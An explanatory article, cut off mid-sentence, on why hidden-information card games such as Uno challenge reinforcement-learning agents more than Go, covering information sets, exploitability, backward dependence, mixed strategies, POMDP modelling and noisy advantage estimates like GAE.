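# Why games with hidden information, such as Uno, are a different problem for learning agents than Go

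## Uno, Go and what each player can see

Uno is a card game for two to ten players, and Go is a board game for two. In Go, both players see every stone on the board and every move as it is made. In Uno, each player holds a hand of cards that the others cannot see. Game theorists call Go a game of perfect information because every player, at every move, knows everything that has happened in the game so far. Uno is a game of imperfect information because players must move without knowing some of that history, such as which cards the others received.

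The distinction matters in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program, called an agent, improves by trial and error. To learn a game, the agent plays it many times and adjusts its play according to the results. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength at Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. This method is harder to apply to card games, and explaining exactly why requires some terms from game theory.

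### The rules of Uno

The standard Uno deck has 108 cards. Each of the four colours has 25 cards: one zero, two each of the numbers 1 to 9, and two each of the action cards Skip, Reverse and Draw Two. The other eight cards, four Wild and four Wild Draw Four, have no colour. Each player starts with seven cards. The dealer turns one card face up to begin the discard pile and leaves the rest face down as the draw pile.

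On each turn a player puts down a card that matches the top discard in colour, number or symbol. A Wild card can go on any card, and whoever plays it names the next colour. A Wild Draw Four works the same way, but a player can use it only when they have no card of the current colour. Players who cannot put down a card draw one. Skip makes the next player miss a turn, and Reverse changes the direction of play. Draw Two makes the next player draw two cards and miss a turn, and Wild Draw Four makes them draw four and miss a turn. When the draw pile runs out, the players shuffle the discards and draw from those. The first player with an empty hand wins.

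Uno's printed rules let players draw even when they hold a playable card. Research versions tend to be stricter. In the version in *Improve Value Estimation of Q Function and Reshape Reward* (Li, 2024), a player with a playable card must play one. The two-player version in *Can Large Language Models Master Complex Card Games?* (2025) has that rule and also makes players play a newly drawn card if it is playable. These differences affect how much players learn about each other's hands.

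### One position

Suppose Ann and Ben play under the strict rules. The first face-up card is a blue 2. Ann plays blue 8, Ben blue 5, Ann red 5, Ben red 1, Ann red 6, Ben green 6 and Ann green 4. Ben then draws a card and keeps it. It is now Ann's turn, and this is who knows what.

| Who knows it | What it is |
|---|---|
| Ann alone | Her hand: green 9, red 4 and a Wild |
| Ben alone | His hand of five cards |
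| Both players | The eight discards and their order; that Ann holds three cards and Ben five; that Ben could not answer the green 4 |
| Nobody | Which 92 cards lie in the draw pile, and in what order |

The first two rows are private information and the third is public information. *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* (Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues, 2019) calls a fact public when all the players learn it in a way that makes it obvious that the others have learned it too, and gives placing a card face up as one example. If Ann had glimpsed one of Ben's cards reflected in a window, both would know that card, but it would not be public, because Ben would not know that Ann had seen it. Information in Uno can also fall between private and public. Under the printed rules, a player hit by a Wild Draw Four may challenge it as illegal, and whoever played it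 must then show their hand to the challenger only.

Players can learn about each other's hidden cards from public events. Ann has not seen 97 of the 108 cards, and Ben holds five of those, which leaves about 64 million possible hands if each physical card counts separately. But Ben drew, and under the strict rules this proves that he had no green card, no 4 and no Wild of either kind. The card he drew was not playable either, or he would have had to play it. Only 63 of the 97 unseen cards could therefore be in his hand, which reduces the number of possible hands to about 7 million. Under the printed rules, Ben could have chosen to draw, so the same event would only suggest that he had no playable card. Ann may also suspect that Ben has few red cards, since he switched from red to green on his previous turn. The strength of that evidence depends on how Ben chooses his cards, which the rules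 do not determine.

Other card games also divide information into private and public. In poker, according to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), the private observations are each player's own cards, and the public ones are the shared cards on the table and the bets. *IRumAI* (2026) presents a learning agent for Indian rummy, where the opponent's hand and the closed deck are hidden, but discards and the cards a player picks up from the discard pile are open. The agent receives a record of these pick-ups because they suggest which cards the opponent wants.

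### Game trees and information sets

A game tree is a diagram of every way a game can go. It starts from a single point and branches at each move. Each point stands for one history, the full list of actions that led there. Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues (2019) give the standard definition in *OpenSpiel*, a software library of games and learning algorithms. This definition also counts deals and dice rolls as actions, taken by an extra player called chance, whose probabilities are fixed. Each complete history ends with a payoff for every player.

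In Go, the player to move knows exactly which point of the tree the game has reached, but Ann, playing Uno, does not. Her information set contains all the game situations she cannot tell apart when she chooses a move. Counting only the possibilities for Ben's current hand, it has about seven million members. Lanctot and colleagues define a game of perfect information as one in which every information set contains a single history, so even one set with more than one history makes the game one of imperfect information.

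A policy, or strategy, is a rule that gives the probability of each move at each information set. Ann's policy cannot call for the red 4 when Ben holds one hand and the green 9 when he holds another, because she cannot see his hand. Her move probabilities must be the same for all seven million hands he might hold. A policy may be deterministic, with one move certain at each information set, or it may choose among several moves at random.

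These definitions normally assume perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they did or saw. Many mathematical guarantees for learning algorithms depend on this assumption. Computer agents do not always have perfect recall, because their designers choose what information they receive. Li's Uno agent receives only its own hand and the top discard. In Ann's seat, it would have no record that Ben had just drawn or that he held five cards. Li argues that information about the other cards is redundant and would slow training. The language models in *LLMs as Agentic Cooperative Players in Multiplayer UNO* (2025) receive more, including recent moves and the name of the next player. Lanctot and colleagues reserve the word "observation" for such a partial view, to distinguish it from everything a player in that position could know.

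The classical game tree also doesn't show what the waiting players know or which facts are public, because it groups histories only from the standpoint of the player whose turn it is. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this information cannot in general be recovered from the tree, and they propose a model in which every observation is divided into a public and a private part. The division is important for search methods, which work from a "public belief state". This state consists of the public information and the probabilities of each player's possible private information, given the players' policies.

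### Best responses, equilibrium and exploitability

How good a policy is depends on its opponents. A best response is a policy that scores highest against particular fixed opponents, though it may do badly against others. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which each policy is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing only their own.

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. Go is such a game, and so is two-player Uno if a win counts +1 and a loss −1. In these games, an equilibrium policy guarantees at least a certain average result, even against an opponent who knows the policy, and no other policy guarantees a higher one. That guarantee does not extend to games with three or more players, which is one complication in judging experiments with Uno.

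Rock-paper-scissors shows how to measure the distance from this ideal. Suppose a win counts +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, for an average of +¼. Always playing rock would average 0, and always playing scissors −¼, so paper is the best response. Against a player who chooses all three with equal probability, every reply averages 0. When both players do this, they are in equilibrium.

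Exploitability is how much more a worst-case opponent can win against a policy than against an equilibrium policy. It is ¼ for the player who favours rock, 1 for one who always plays rock, and 0 for one who mixes the three equally. Lanctot and colleagues define it for a pair of policies, as half the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response. If the player who favours rock meets one who mixes equally, only the second player can gain by switching, so the pair's exploitability is ⅛. Published numbers are therefore comparable only when they follow the same convention. In a game of Uno's size, finding the worst-case opponent is itself a hard problem.

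A strategy with low exploitability limits average losses, but it may not take full advantage of a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move at random with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent, even one who always plays rock and would lose every game to paper.

### Rewards, values and self-play

To improve, a learning agent needs rewards, which are numbers it receives after its moves. The return is the total reward from one game. In most board and card games, every reward before the end is zero. In Li's set-up for Uno, the winner receives +1 when the game finishes and everyone else receives −1, so each player's return equals that final reward.

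Most methods also use a value function, sometimes called a critic: a learned estimate of the expected return from a situation. In symbols, the true value of an information set s is

v(s) = E[G | s],

the average of the return G over all the ways in which a game that has reached s may continue. A value of 0.2 in two-player Uno would correspond to a 60 per cent chance of winning. That average presupposes particular policies for all the players, including the opponents. Lanctot and colleagues regard this as the main challenge of learning with several agents: no agent can maximise its return in isolation, because the return also depends on what the others do.

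Agents usually train by self-play, which means playing against their own current or past versions. Self-play needs no human games and supplies opponents of suitable strength at every stage. However, the opponents change as the agent learns, which changes the values the agent is trying to estimate.

### What hidden information is not

People easily confuse chance with hidden information because card games have both. Backgammon has chance without hidden information, since its players roll dice but both see the roll and the whole board. Lanctot and colleagues class it as a game of perfect information with chance events, though some writers reserve "perfect information" for games without any chance. Phantom tic-tac-toe involves no dice or cards, but the players do not see where the opponent has moved. If everyone in Uno laid their hands face up, the game would belong with backgammon, because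 the next card from the draw pile would be equally unknown to every player.

Incomplete information differs from imperfect information in that players do not know the structure of the game, usually what the outcomes are worth to the others. A bidder at an auction, for example, rarely knows what the painting is worth to rival bidders. Uno is a game of complete information, since everyone knows the rules and knows that the others want to win. Theorists often convert incomplete information into imperfect information by assuming that each player's preferences are drawn at random at the start and hidden from the other players, as cards are.

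Simultaneous moves do count as hidden information, as Lanctot and colleagues show with rock-paper-scissors. If the first player writes down a choice and lays the paper face down, and the second player then does the same, the players move in turn but the game is essentially the same. The second player can't tell which of the three choices the first player wrote down, so the three possible positions form a single information set.

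### How Uno differs from Go

Five differences separate the two games, and only the first of them is hidden information.

| | Go | Uno |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden hands | None | Each player sees only their own hand |
| Shuffling | None | The deal, every draw and every reshuffle depend on chance |
| Players | 2 | 2 to 10 |
| Length | Usually 150 to 300 moves | About 45 moves between two players who move at random; mostly 40 to 80 rounds with three players |
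| Size | About 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions | About 10¹⁶³ information sets |

An agent may learn Uno badly because of the game's chance, hidden information, length or size. One way to find the cause is to look at games that have only some of these features, such as backgammon, which involves chance but hides nothing from the players, or very small poker games, which have hidden information but are short and simple.

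Li recorded 100,000 three-player games of Uno, a few of which ran beyond 200 rounds. Zha, Lai and colleagues (2019) timed random play in *RLCard*, a toolkit of card games for reinforcement learning that Li and others use for their Uno experiments. Dividing the time for a million games by the time per move gives about 45 moves per game in Uno and about three in limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker. Uno is long for a card game, but a normal game of Go is longer. Unlike Go, Uno has no upper limit on length, since the players can reshuffle the discards repeatedly.

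Size does not set Uno apart from Go either. A Go board has 361 points, each of them empty, black or white, which gives an upper bound of about 1.74 × 10¹⁷² arrangements, according to MathWorld. The computer scientist John Tromp and his colleagues found the exact number of legal positions, which has 171 digits (American Go E-Journal, 2016). Go's positions and Uno's information sets are not quite equivalent, but there are too many of either for any method that has to visit every case. Go also offers far more moves per turn, about 250 on average, whereas Li's encoding of Uno has 61 actions in all, most of them illegal at any given moment.

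For each game in their toolkit, Zha and colleagues estimated the number of information sets and their average size, both of which vary between games. An information set is a situation as one player sees it, and a complete policy would need an entry for each. Its size is the number of actual game states that fit what the player sees, which in Go is always one.

| Game | Information sets | Average number of situations in each |
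|---|---|---|
| Leduc hold'em (a toy poker game with six cards) | 10² | 10² |
| Limit Texas hold'em (fixed bet sizes) | 10¹⁴ | 10³ |
| No-limit Texas hold'em (free bet sizes) | 10¹⁶² | 10³ |
| Uno | 10¹⁶³ | 10¹⁰ |

The table's estimates are rough. In Leduc hold'em, a player who has seen one of the six cards has at most five possibilities for the opponent's single card, so an average of 10² is too high if it counts hidden cards. The estimates for the larger games are closer. A Texas hold'em player who has seen only their own two cards faces 1,225 possible opposing hands, which agrees with 10³. In two-player Uno, a player has not seen 100 of the cards at the start, and the opponent's seven could form about 16 billion hands, close to the table's 10¹⁰. That count treats identical cards, such as the two red 7s, as different; counting them as the same leaves a few hundred million hands.

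No-limit hold'em and Uno have almost the same number of information sets, but an Uno player's information set is about ten million times larger on average. A program can keep a probability for each of 1,225 poker hands, but doing the same for billions of possibilities in Uno is much harder. The average is even larger in mahjong, where Zha and colleagues put it at 10⁴⁸.

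## Why hidden information changes what a position is worth

In Go, the value of a position does not depend on how the players reached it. If two masters and two beginners arrive at the same arrangement of stones, the best moves from there are the same for both pairs. In Uno, the value of a position does depend on how the players reached it, and much of the trouble that hidden information causes for learning agents follows from this.

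### Backward induction

Backward induction solves a game from its end. A finished game has a known result, say +1 if Black won and −1 if White won. One move before the end, the player to move can compare the results of all the legal moves and take the best, which gives that position a value too. The same comparison then works two moves before the end, three moves before, and so on back to the empty board. If V(s) is the value of position s to Black, and s′ stands for any position that one legal move can produce, then

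V(s) = the largest V(s′) when Black is to move, or the smallest V(s′) when White is to move.

No computer could carry out this calculation for all of Go's positions, but the argument shows that the values exist. *Games with infinite past* (2025) notes that backward induction yields an equilibrium in perfect-information games of limited length. This equilibrium is "subgame perfect", meaning the policies remain in equilibrium from every position onward, even from positions that good players would never reach. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) proves that the procedure leaves at least one best move at every decision point, and that the player doesn't need to randomize. Black can make the same move every time, and even announce it in advance, without doing worse.

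*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) points out that each position in a two-player zero-sum game with perfect information has only one value. With more players, a position can have more than one value even when nothing is hidden. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara play Uno with their hands face up. Ann can no longer win, but her next card decides whether Ben or Cara does. Both of her moves are equally good for her, so the position may be worth +1 or −1 to Ben, depending on which she chooses.

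Chance complicates the value of a position less than hidden information does. In backgammon, a position before a roll of the dice is worth the average of the positions that can follow, weighted by probabilities that the rules fix. The players' past behaviour still has no effect on the value.

A position must sometimes include some of the game's history. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2023), in *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, mention that the board alone does not quite describe a position completely in Go or chess, because of rules about repetition. According to lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), an American engineering college, AlphaGo Zero's network therefore received the current board and the seven before it. Both players have seen those boards, so including them causes no difficulty.

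### How AlphaZero uses position values

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a single number v, which estimates the expected result. Before each move, the program simulates many continuations, uses v to evaluate the position where each one stops, and averages these values for each possible first move. It runs more simulations of moves with high averages, then plays each move with a probability equal to that move's share of the simulations.

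The finished game supplies the lesson. Training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

plus a small penalty on large network weights. Here z is the actual result, π(a) is the probability that the search gave to move a, and p(a) is the probability that the network gave it. The first term pulls the value estimate towards the result, and the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search. In a 100-game match at Go, AlphaZero beat a version of AlphaGo Zero with three days of training by 60 games to 40.

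This design relies on position values in two ways. First, the search starts from the current position and ignores every other branch of the game tree, which is safe because the best play from here does not depend on what could have happened elsewhere. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, observe that nearly every AI for perfect-information games has used this independence of branches, and that it allowed researchers to solve checkers by splitting the game into smaller parts. Second, the search stops after a limited number of moves and uses v in place of everything that would follow, which is safe because one number per position is enough to rank the moves. Hidden information can make both shortcuts fail.

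### Coin Toss

Brown and Sandholm demonstrate the dependence between branches with a small game they call Coin Toss. A fair coin lands heads or tails, and only the first player sees it. That player may sell the coin, which ends the game, or play on. If the first player plays on, the second player guesses how the coin landed. The table gives the first player's payoffs in dollars, and the guesser's are the opposite. (The original game also lets the guesser forfeit, which is never worthwhile.)

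| | Coin shows heads | Coin shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| First player sells | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| First player plays on, guesser says heads | −1 | +1 |
| First player plays on, guesser says tails | +1 | −1 |

The guesser has to consider the prices for selling, even though it acts only when the first player plays on. Without those prices, the payoffs are symmetrical, which suggests guessing heads half the time. Playing on then averages zero for the first player, whichever way the coin landed, so the first player can sell on heads and play on with tails, for an average of $0.25 a game.

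Let q be the probability that the guesser says heads. Playing on then earns the first player an average of 1 − 2q when the coin shows heads and 2q − 1 when it shows tails. At q = ¼, these averages are $0.50 and −$0.50, the same as the prices for selling, so the first player averages zero whatever they do. The guesser cannot do better, because the first player can average zero by always selling. For any other q, a first player who responds well averages |q − ¼|, which is $0.25 if the guesser always says tails and $0.75 if the guesser always says heads.

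If heads instead sells for −$0.50 and tails for +$0.50, the same calculation gives q = ¾. The guesser's observations, choices and payoffs are the same as before. Only the prices for a sale that the first player has already turned down have changed, but a guesser who kept q at ¼ would now lose $0.50 a game on average.

The selling price matters because it affects which coins the first player is tempted to play with instead of selling. A Go player never has to infer hidden information from the moves an opponent rejected, because the whole board is visible.

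### The value of an information set

When the first player plays on, the guesser's information set contains two situations, one with heads and one with tails. Brown and Sandholm define the value of an information set I as a weighted average:

v(I) = Σ r(h) v(h) / Σ r(h).

Both sums run over every situation h in the set. The value v(h) assumes particular policies for the rest of the game. The weight r(h) is the probability of reaching h, counting only chance and the other players' choices. The player's own earlier choices can be left out because, if the player has perfect recall, they contribute the same factor to every situation in the set, and that factor cancels out.

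Suppose the first player plays on three-quarters of the time when the coin lands heads and half the time when it lands tails, a policy that Brown and Sandholm use as an example. The weights are ½ × ¾ = ⅜ for heads and ½ × ½ = ¼ for tails. When the first player plays on, the coin is therefore heads with probability 0.6, and saying heads is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 to the guesser. If the first player instead always plays on with tails and never with heads, the weights become 0 and ½, and saying heads is worth −1. The guesser observes the same event in both cases, so the difference in value comes entirely from the first player's policy.

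In Go, each information set contains one situation, so the formula reduces to r(h)v(h)/r(h) = v(h). The weight r(h) cancels, so the value does not depend on how the players behaved earlier.

Uno has millions of weights where Coin Toss has two, but they work the same way. In the earlier example, Ann holds a green 9, a red 4 and a Wild, and Ben holds five cards she cannot see. Two of his possible hands differ only in one card, which is a red 7 in one and a yellow 7 in the other, and in both hands his remaining cards never gave him a choice. The shuffle makes both hands equally likely. But if Ben has the red 7, he chose not to play it when he played the red 1 on a red 5, and again when he played the green 6 on a red 6. With the yellow 7, he had no other card to play either time.

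How much this tells Ann depends on how Ben plays:

| Ben's policy | Weight of the red 7 hand | Weight of the yellow 7 hand | Probability of the red 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random among playable cards | ¼ | 1 | 1/5 |
| Always plays his lowest card | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Keeps the current colour whenever he can | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Ben could answer Ann's red 4 with the red 7 but not with the yellow card. If playing the red 4 is worth 0.1 to Ann when Ben holds the red 7 and 0.5 when he holds the yellow card, its overall value is 0.42, 0.3 or 0.5 under Ben's three possible policies. Ann therefore cannot calculate the value of her move from only the rules and the cards she has seen, because it also depends on how Ben plays, and she needs some assumption about that.

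Sokota and colleagues call this the backward dependence problem, and show that it makes backward induction fail in an even simpler game. One player secretly chooses a side of a coin, and a partner then tries to choose the same side. Both score 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Backward induction should begin with the partner's choice, because it is the last move. But if the first player chooses heads with probability p, the partner's best choice is worth max(p, 1 − p), which is ½ if the first player chose either side with equal probability and 1 if the partner can be certain of the choice. Evaluating the last move therefore requires a policy for the first move, which backward induction would only compute later.

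A value function can avoid the problem if its input covers more than one player's view. *Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2019) proves that, in two-player zero-sum games, public information provides the minimum context needed to compute optimal values.

### Rock-paper-scissors with doubled stakes

Even when an agent knows the correct value of every position, it may not be able to work out how to play. Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018), in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, illustrate this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which any win or loss involving scissors counts double. These are the first player's payoffs:

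| | Opponent plays rock | Opponent plays paper | Opponent plays scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| Scissors | −2 | +2 | 0 |

If the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, rock earns 2s − p on average, paper earns r − 2s, and scissors earns 2p − 2r. All three averages are zero when r = p = 2s. Since the probabilities add to 1, the equilibrium policy is 0.4 for rock, 0.4 for paper and 0.2 for scissors. The game is symmetrical, so both players use the same policy.

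The problem for search shows up when we treat the game as one in which the first player chooses secretly and the second then replies. A program searching one move ahead would look up the equilibrium value of the position after each of the first player's choices and find zero every time. Since every policy then has the same value, the program cannot tell which ones an opponent can exploit. Always playing rock loses 1 point a game to an opponent who replies with paper, and always playing scissors loses 2 points a game to rock. Choosing all three equally often, which was safe in the ordinary game, loses ⅓ of a point a game to rock.

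More training would not help, because the zeros are already correct. In Go, three moves with equal values would be interchangeable, but here the values are zero only while the second player keeps to the 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 mixture. If the first player starts choosing rock every time, the opponent can switch to paper, and the value of the position after rock falls from 0 to −1. The value of a move can therefore depend on how often the player chooses it, as Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues emphasise when they explain why AlphaZero's method is unsound for games with hidden information.

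The first player's guaranteed average, for any mixture r, p and s of their own, is

−max(2s − p, r − 2s, 2p − 2r).

This function has a single peak of zero at 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and is negative everywhere else. Searching one move ahead with fixed values replaces it with a function that is zero everywhere. Search methods for hidden-information games have to restore the peak, for example by letting the opponent choose among several policies at the point where the search stops.

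Coin Toss has the same feature. At equilibrium, the first player plays on equally often with heads and tails, so the guesser should believe the two are equally likely. Either guess then averages zero for the guesser, but a first player who changes strategy can exploit any policy except saying heads exactly a quarter of the time. The guesser cannot find that policy from a correct belief about the hidden coin alone.

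### Why good play is often random

In matching pennies, two players each choose a side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, checks the four possible pairs of choices and finds that in each one the loser would gain by switching, so no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. The only equilibrium has both players choosing each side half the time, so that neither can predict the other's choice.

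Private cards add another reason to randomise, since a player who always does the same thing with a given card reveals it. Garrido-Merchán also works through Kuhn poker, a three-card game with a jack, queen and king. Each player receives one card, puts one chip into the pot, and can then bet one more. If the first player bet with the king but never with the jack, an opponent holding the queen could safely fold to every bet. If the first player bet equally often with both, the opponent should always call, because calling risks one chip to win three. The opponent breaks even on calling when one bet in four is a bluff with the jack, so in equilibrium the first player bets three times as often with the king as with the jack.

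How often to bluff with the jack thus depends on what the player would have done with the king, a card they do not hold. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) explain that this is true of hidden information in general, because the value of a decision depends partly on what the players would have done in circumstances that did not arise. They also report that strong play in Stratego, a board game in which players conceal the identities of their pieces, requires so much randomness that competent players beat top players more often than in chess. Their program, Ataraxos, still reached superhuman strength at the game through self-play and search, so these difficulties do not rule out learning by self-play.

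Uno's printed rules let players bluff with the Wild Draw Four by playing it illegally. If nobody ever did this, there would be no reason to challenge the card, but if nobody ever challenged it, bluffing would carry no risk. Hidden information therefore makes random play necessary here. Many other turns need no randomness, because the player has only one playable card or has a move that is best against every hand the opponent might hold.

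Some learning methods cannot represent a random policy properly. Q-learning, for example, estimates the value of each available move, and the trained agent usually takes the highest-valued one. In the doubled game, the correct value of all three moves is zero. An agent that breaks ties by always taking the first move on its list becomes predictable. If it breaks them at random, it plays each move a third of the time and loses on average to an opponent who always plays rock. Softmax, a common formula that gives higher-valued moves higher probabilities, also assigns a third to each move when the values are equal. No rule that uses only the three zeros can recover the mixture 0.4, 0.4, 0.2.

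In practice, the estimates are rarely exactly equal, so the agent picks one move, the opponent learns to beat it, and the agent switches to another. Garrido-Merchán warns that a flat learning curve in such a game may hide an endless cycle like this, which the section on fictitious play examines. An agent that learns the probabilities themselves can at least represent the right mixture, though its training may still fail to find it.

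### Uno as a single-agent problem

Reinforcement learning has a standard model for one agent acting with incomplete knowledge, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The environment has a state that the agent cannot fully see. After each action, the state changes with fixed probabilities and the agent receives a new observation. A programmer can fit Uno into this model by treating Ben as part of the environment, like the shuffled deck.

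If Ben's policy never changes, the model is exact. The hidden state consists of his hand, the order of the draw pile and anything he remembers that affects his play. When Ann plays a card, that state determines the probabilities of Ben's possible replies and of the situations she could face on her next turn. *Easy as ABCs* (2024) divides a multiplayer game into POMDPs in this way, one for each player. Garrido-Merchán proves that, for a broad class of games, the best policy in the resulting single-agent problem is a best response to the fixed opponents.

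The model still works if Ben secretly chooses among several policies before the game. *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (2025) makes his choice part of the hidden state, so the agent can gather evidence about it during play. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) uses a simpler description that relies on perfect recall. Because the agent remembers the whole history, a single policy that randomises move by move can replace Ben's secret choice. Finding a best response to such a mixture is still intractable in general, as *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* shows. For a fixed opponent in poker, though, Brown, Sandholm and Amos regard the task as far easier than solving the game.

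Ann does not need to randomise against opponents whose strategies are fixed. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games* (2022) notes that some deterministic policy is always a best response to them. The examples above in which randomness was necessary all involved an opponent who could adapt, and hidden cards alone would not have required it.

An agent with limited memory is an exception. Garrido-Merchán describes a corridor of four cells in which the two middle cells look the same. An agent that counts its steps can tell them apart, but an agent that acts only on what it sees now may get stuck if it always moves the same way and may do better by moving at random. Li's Uno agent, which sees only its own hand and the top discard, could in principle benefit from randomness for the same reason, even against opponents whose strategy never changes.

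In Coin Toss, a single-agent solution can fail when the opponent changes strategy. Suppose the guesser has watched the first player play on with three-quarters of heads and half of tails, and assumes this will never change. The coin shows heads 60 per cent of the time when the first player plays on, so the best response is always to say heads. This earns the guesser about $0.19 a game while the first player's strategy stays the same, whereas saying heads a quarter of the time would only break even. But a first player who notices can sell every coin that shows heads and play on with every tails, and the guesser then loses $0.75 a game. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) makes a similar point using an uneven form of matching pennies, where the best reply depends on a belief about the opponent's choice and the opponent can still choose differently.

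In self-play, Ben is learning too. Whenever his policy changes, Ann's problem changes, because he replies differently to her cards and his earlier moves become evidence for different hands. Garrido-Merchán points out that the games stored for training then come from policies the opponent no longer uses. A value estimate built from those games averages over many versions of Ben and may not be correct for any of them.

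Go agents also train against changing opponents, but their value estimates have a fixed target. Backward induction gives each position one value, and a best move secures at least that value against any opponent. What an agent learns about a position can therefore remain valid as both players improve. In Uno, the correct value of an information set can change with the opponent's policy, even if the visible cards are the same.

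An agent alone in its environment can summarise everything it has seen as a set of probabilities for the hidden state. With two players, as Garrido-Merchán explains, probabilities for the cards are not enough. Ben's next move depends on what he has seen and on what he thinks Ann holds, which depends on how he interprets her earlier moves. Ann would need beliefs about Ben's beliefs, including his beliefs about hers, and so on without end. Fixing Ben's policy removes this regress, because the policy converts whatever Ben knows directly into probabilities for his next card.

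The single-agent model is therefore a sound choice for an Uno agent that will only ever play against the same unchanging programs.

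## Sparse rewards, luck and the credit for a good move

Even against opponents who never change, an Uno agent has to work out which of its moves helped it win. This is called the credit assignment problem, and it is hard because the agent has to learn about dozens of separate decisions from a single result. Researchers often blame the difficulty on sparse rewards, which means that most moves bring no reward and the agent has to wait for a signal. Li lists sparse rewards among the reasons hidden-information games have been harder for learning agents than Go, and considers Uno a severe case because a game can continue after the draw pile runs out. Zha and colleagues also list them among the challenges their card-game toolkit is meant to address.

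How long an agent waits for its reward depends on the length of the game and the scoring rules, not on whether the cards are hidden. Go, like Uno, gives a reward only at the end, and its games are usually longer. Some hidden-information games give rewards often, since a hand of limit hold'em can be over after a few moves.

### What the result of a game reveals

AlphaZero learns from the final result and from its search, which supplies a target for every move. A game of 200 moves therefore provides 200 targets for choosing moves. A good move by the losing side can still become more likely, because the search evaluated it before the result was known. Ordinary search cannot supply equally reliable targets in Uno, where the value of a position depends on how the players behave.

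Without search targets, an agent has to learn from the results of games, and in card games those results depend heavily on luck. Suppose one card gives Ann a 52 per cent chance of winning and another gives her 50 per cent. Their average returns are 0.04 and 0, but each game returns +1 or −1. Ann would have to play each card about 5,000 times from the same situation before the difference between the averages was twice its standard error.

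The deal and the draws would cause much of this noise even if all the hands were face up. Hidden information adds two difficulties. First, good players have to randomise, so some of the noise remains however well they play. Second, the agent may not see the facts that explain a result. *Suphx* (Li, Koyamada and colleagues, 2020) describes this difficulty in mahjong, where the quality of a discard depends on tiles that the player cannot see. This makes it hard for a program to connect its reward with what it observed.

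### Temporal-difference errors

Many agents for these games use policy-gradient methods, which make a move more likely when its estimated advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative. The simplest estimate is the return minus the critic's value for the position before the move. If that value was 0.2 and Ann won, for a return of 1, her move's estimated advantage would be 0.8, which would include the effects of all the luck after her move.

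A temporal-difference (TD) error measures a smaller step, the change in value from one situation to the next:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

Here rₜ is the reward after move t and V is the critic. A discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less, but we set it to 1 here. Suppose the critic's value for Ann is 0.2 at first, 0.3 after she plays a card and −0.1 after Ben replies, and she then wins with her next card. The three errors are +0.1, −0.4 and +1.1.

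Generalised advantage estimation, or GAE, adds these errors together and gives less weight to later ones:

Âₜ = δₜ + (λγ)δₜ₊₁ + (λγ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, the estimate for Ann's first card is 0.1, the change in value that immediately followed it. At λ = 1, the intermediate values cancel and the estimate is 0.8, the return minus the initial value. At λ = 0.5, it is 0.1 − 0.2 + 0.275 = 0.175. Raising λ makes the estimate depend less on the critic's mistakes and more on luck later in the game. Researchers commonly choose 0.9 or 0.95, so a good deal of that luck still affects the estimate.

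### Matching pennies with a perfect critic

*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) uses matching pennies to show that the noise remains even when the critic is accurate. The first player gets +1 if the two choices match and −1 if they differ. The table covers the case where the first player chooses heads, the critic is exact, and γ and λ both equal 1.

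| | Second player sees the choice | Second player does not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Value before the choice | −1 | 0 |
| Value after heads | −1 | 0 |
| First TD error | 0 | 0 |
| Final reward | −1 | +1 or −1 |
| Second TD error | 0 | +1 or −1 |
| GAE estimate for heads | 0 | +1 or −1 |
| True advantage of heads | 0 | 0 |

If the second player sees the first player choose heads, they always reply with tails. The first player loses every time, but the exact critic predicts the loss, so both errors are zero. If the choice is hidden, the second player mixes heads and tails equally. The first player's choice still has an advantage of zero, but GAE's estimate for heads is never zero, because it is positive in half of the games and negative in the other half.

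The second player's two replies are equally good on average, given what that player knows. But a critic that is given the first choice as input scores one reply as a win and the other as a loss, so its value estimate jumps when the second player picks. In a game like Go, an optimal player randomises only between moves that are equally good in the actual position, so the value doesn't jump.

The estimates in the hidden version average zero, so GAE is not biased here. They still disturb learning because each update uses a limited number of games. With 100 games in which the first player chose heads, the average estimate would typically be off by about 0.1, and the update would push the policy away from an even mixture purely by chance.

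### Values for moves that nobody played

Fan and Farina reduce this noise with an estimator they call Q-boosting. Its critic gives each available move a value Q(s, a), and the value of the situation is the average over the policy:

V(s) = Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a).

The new error compares what follows a move with that move's own value:

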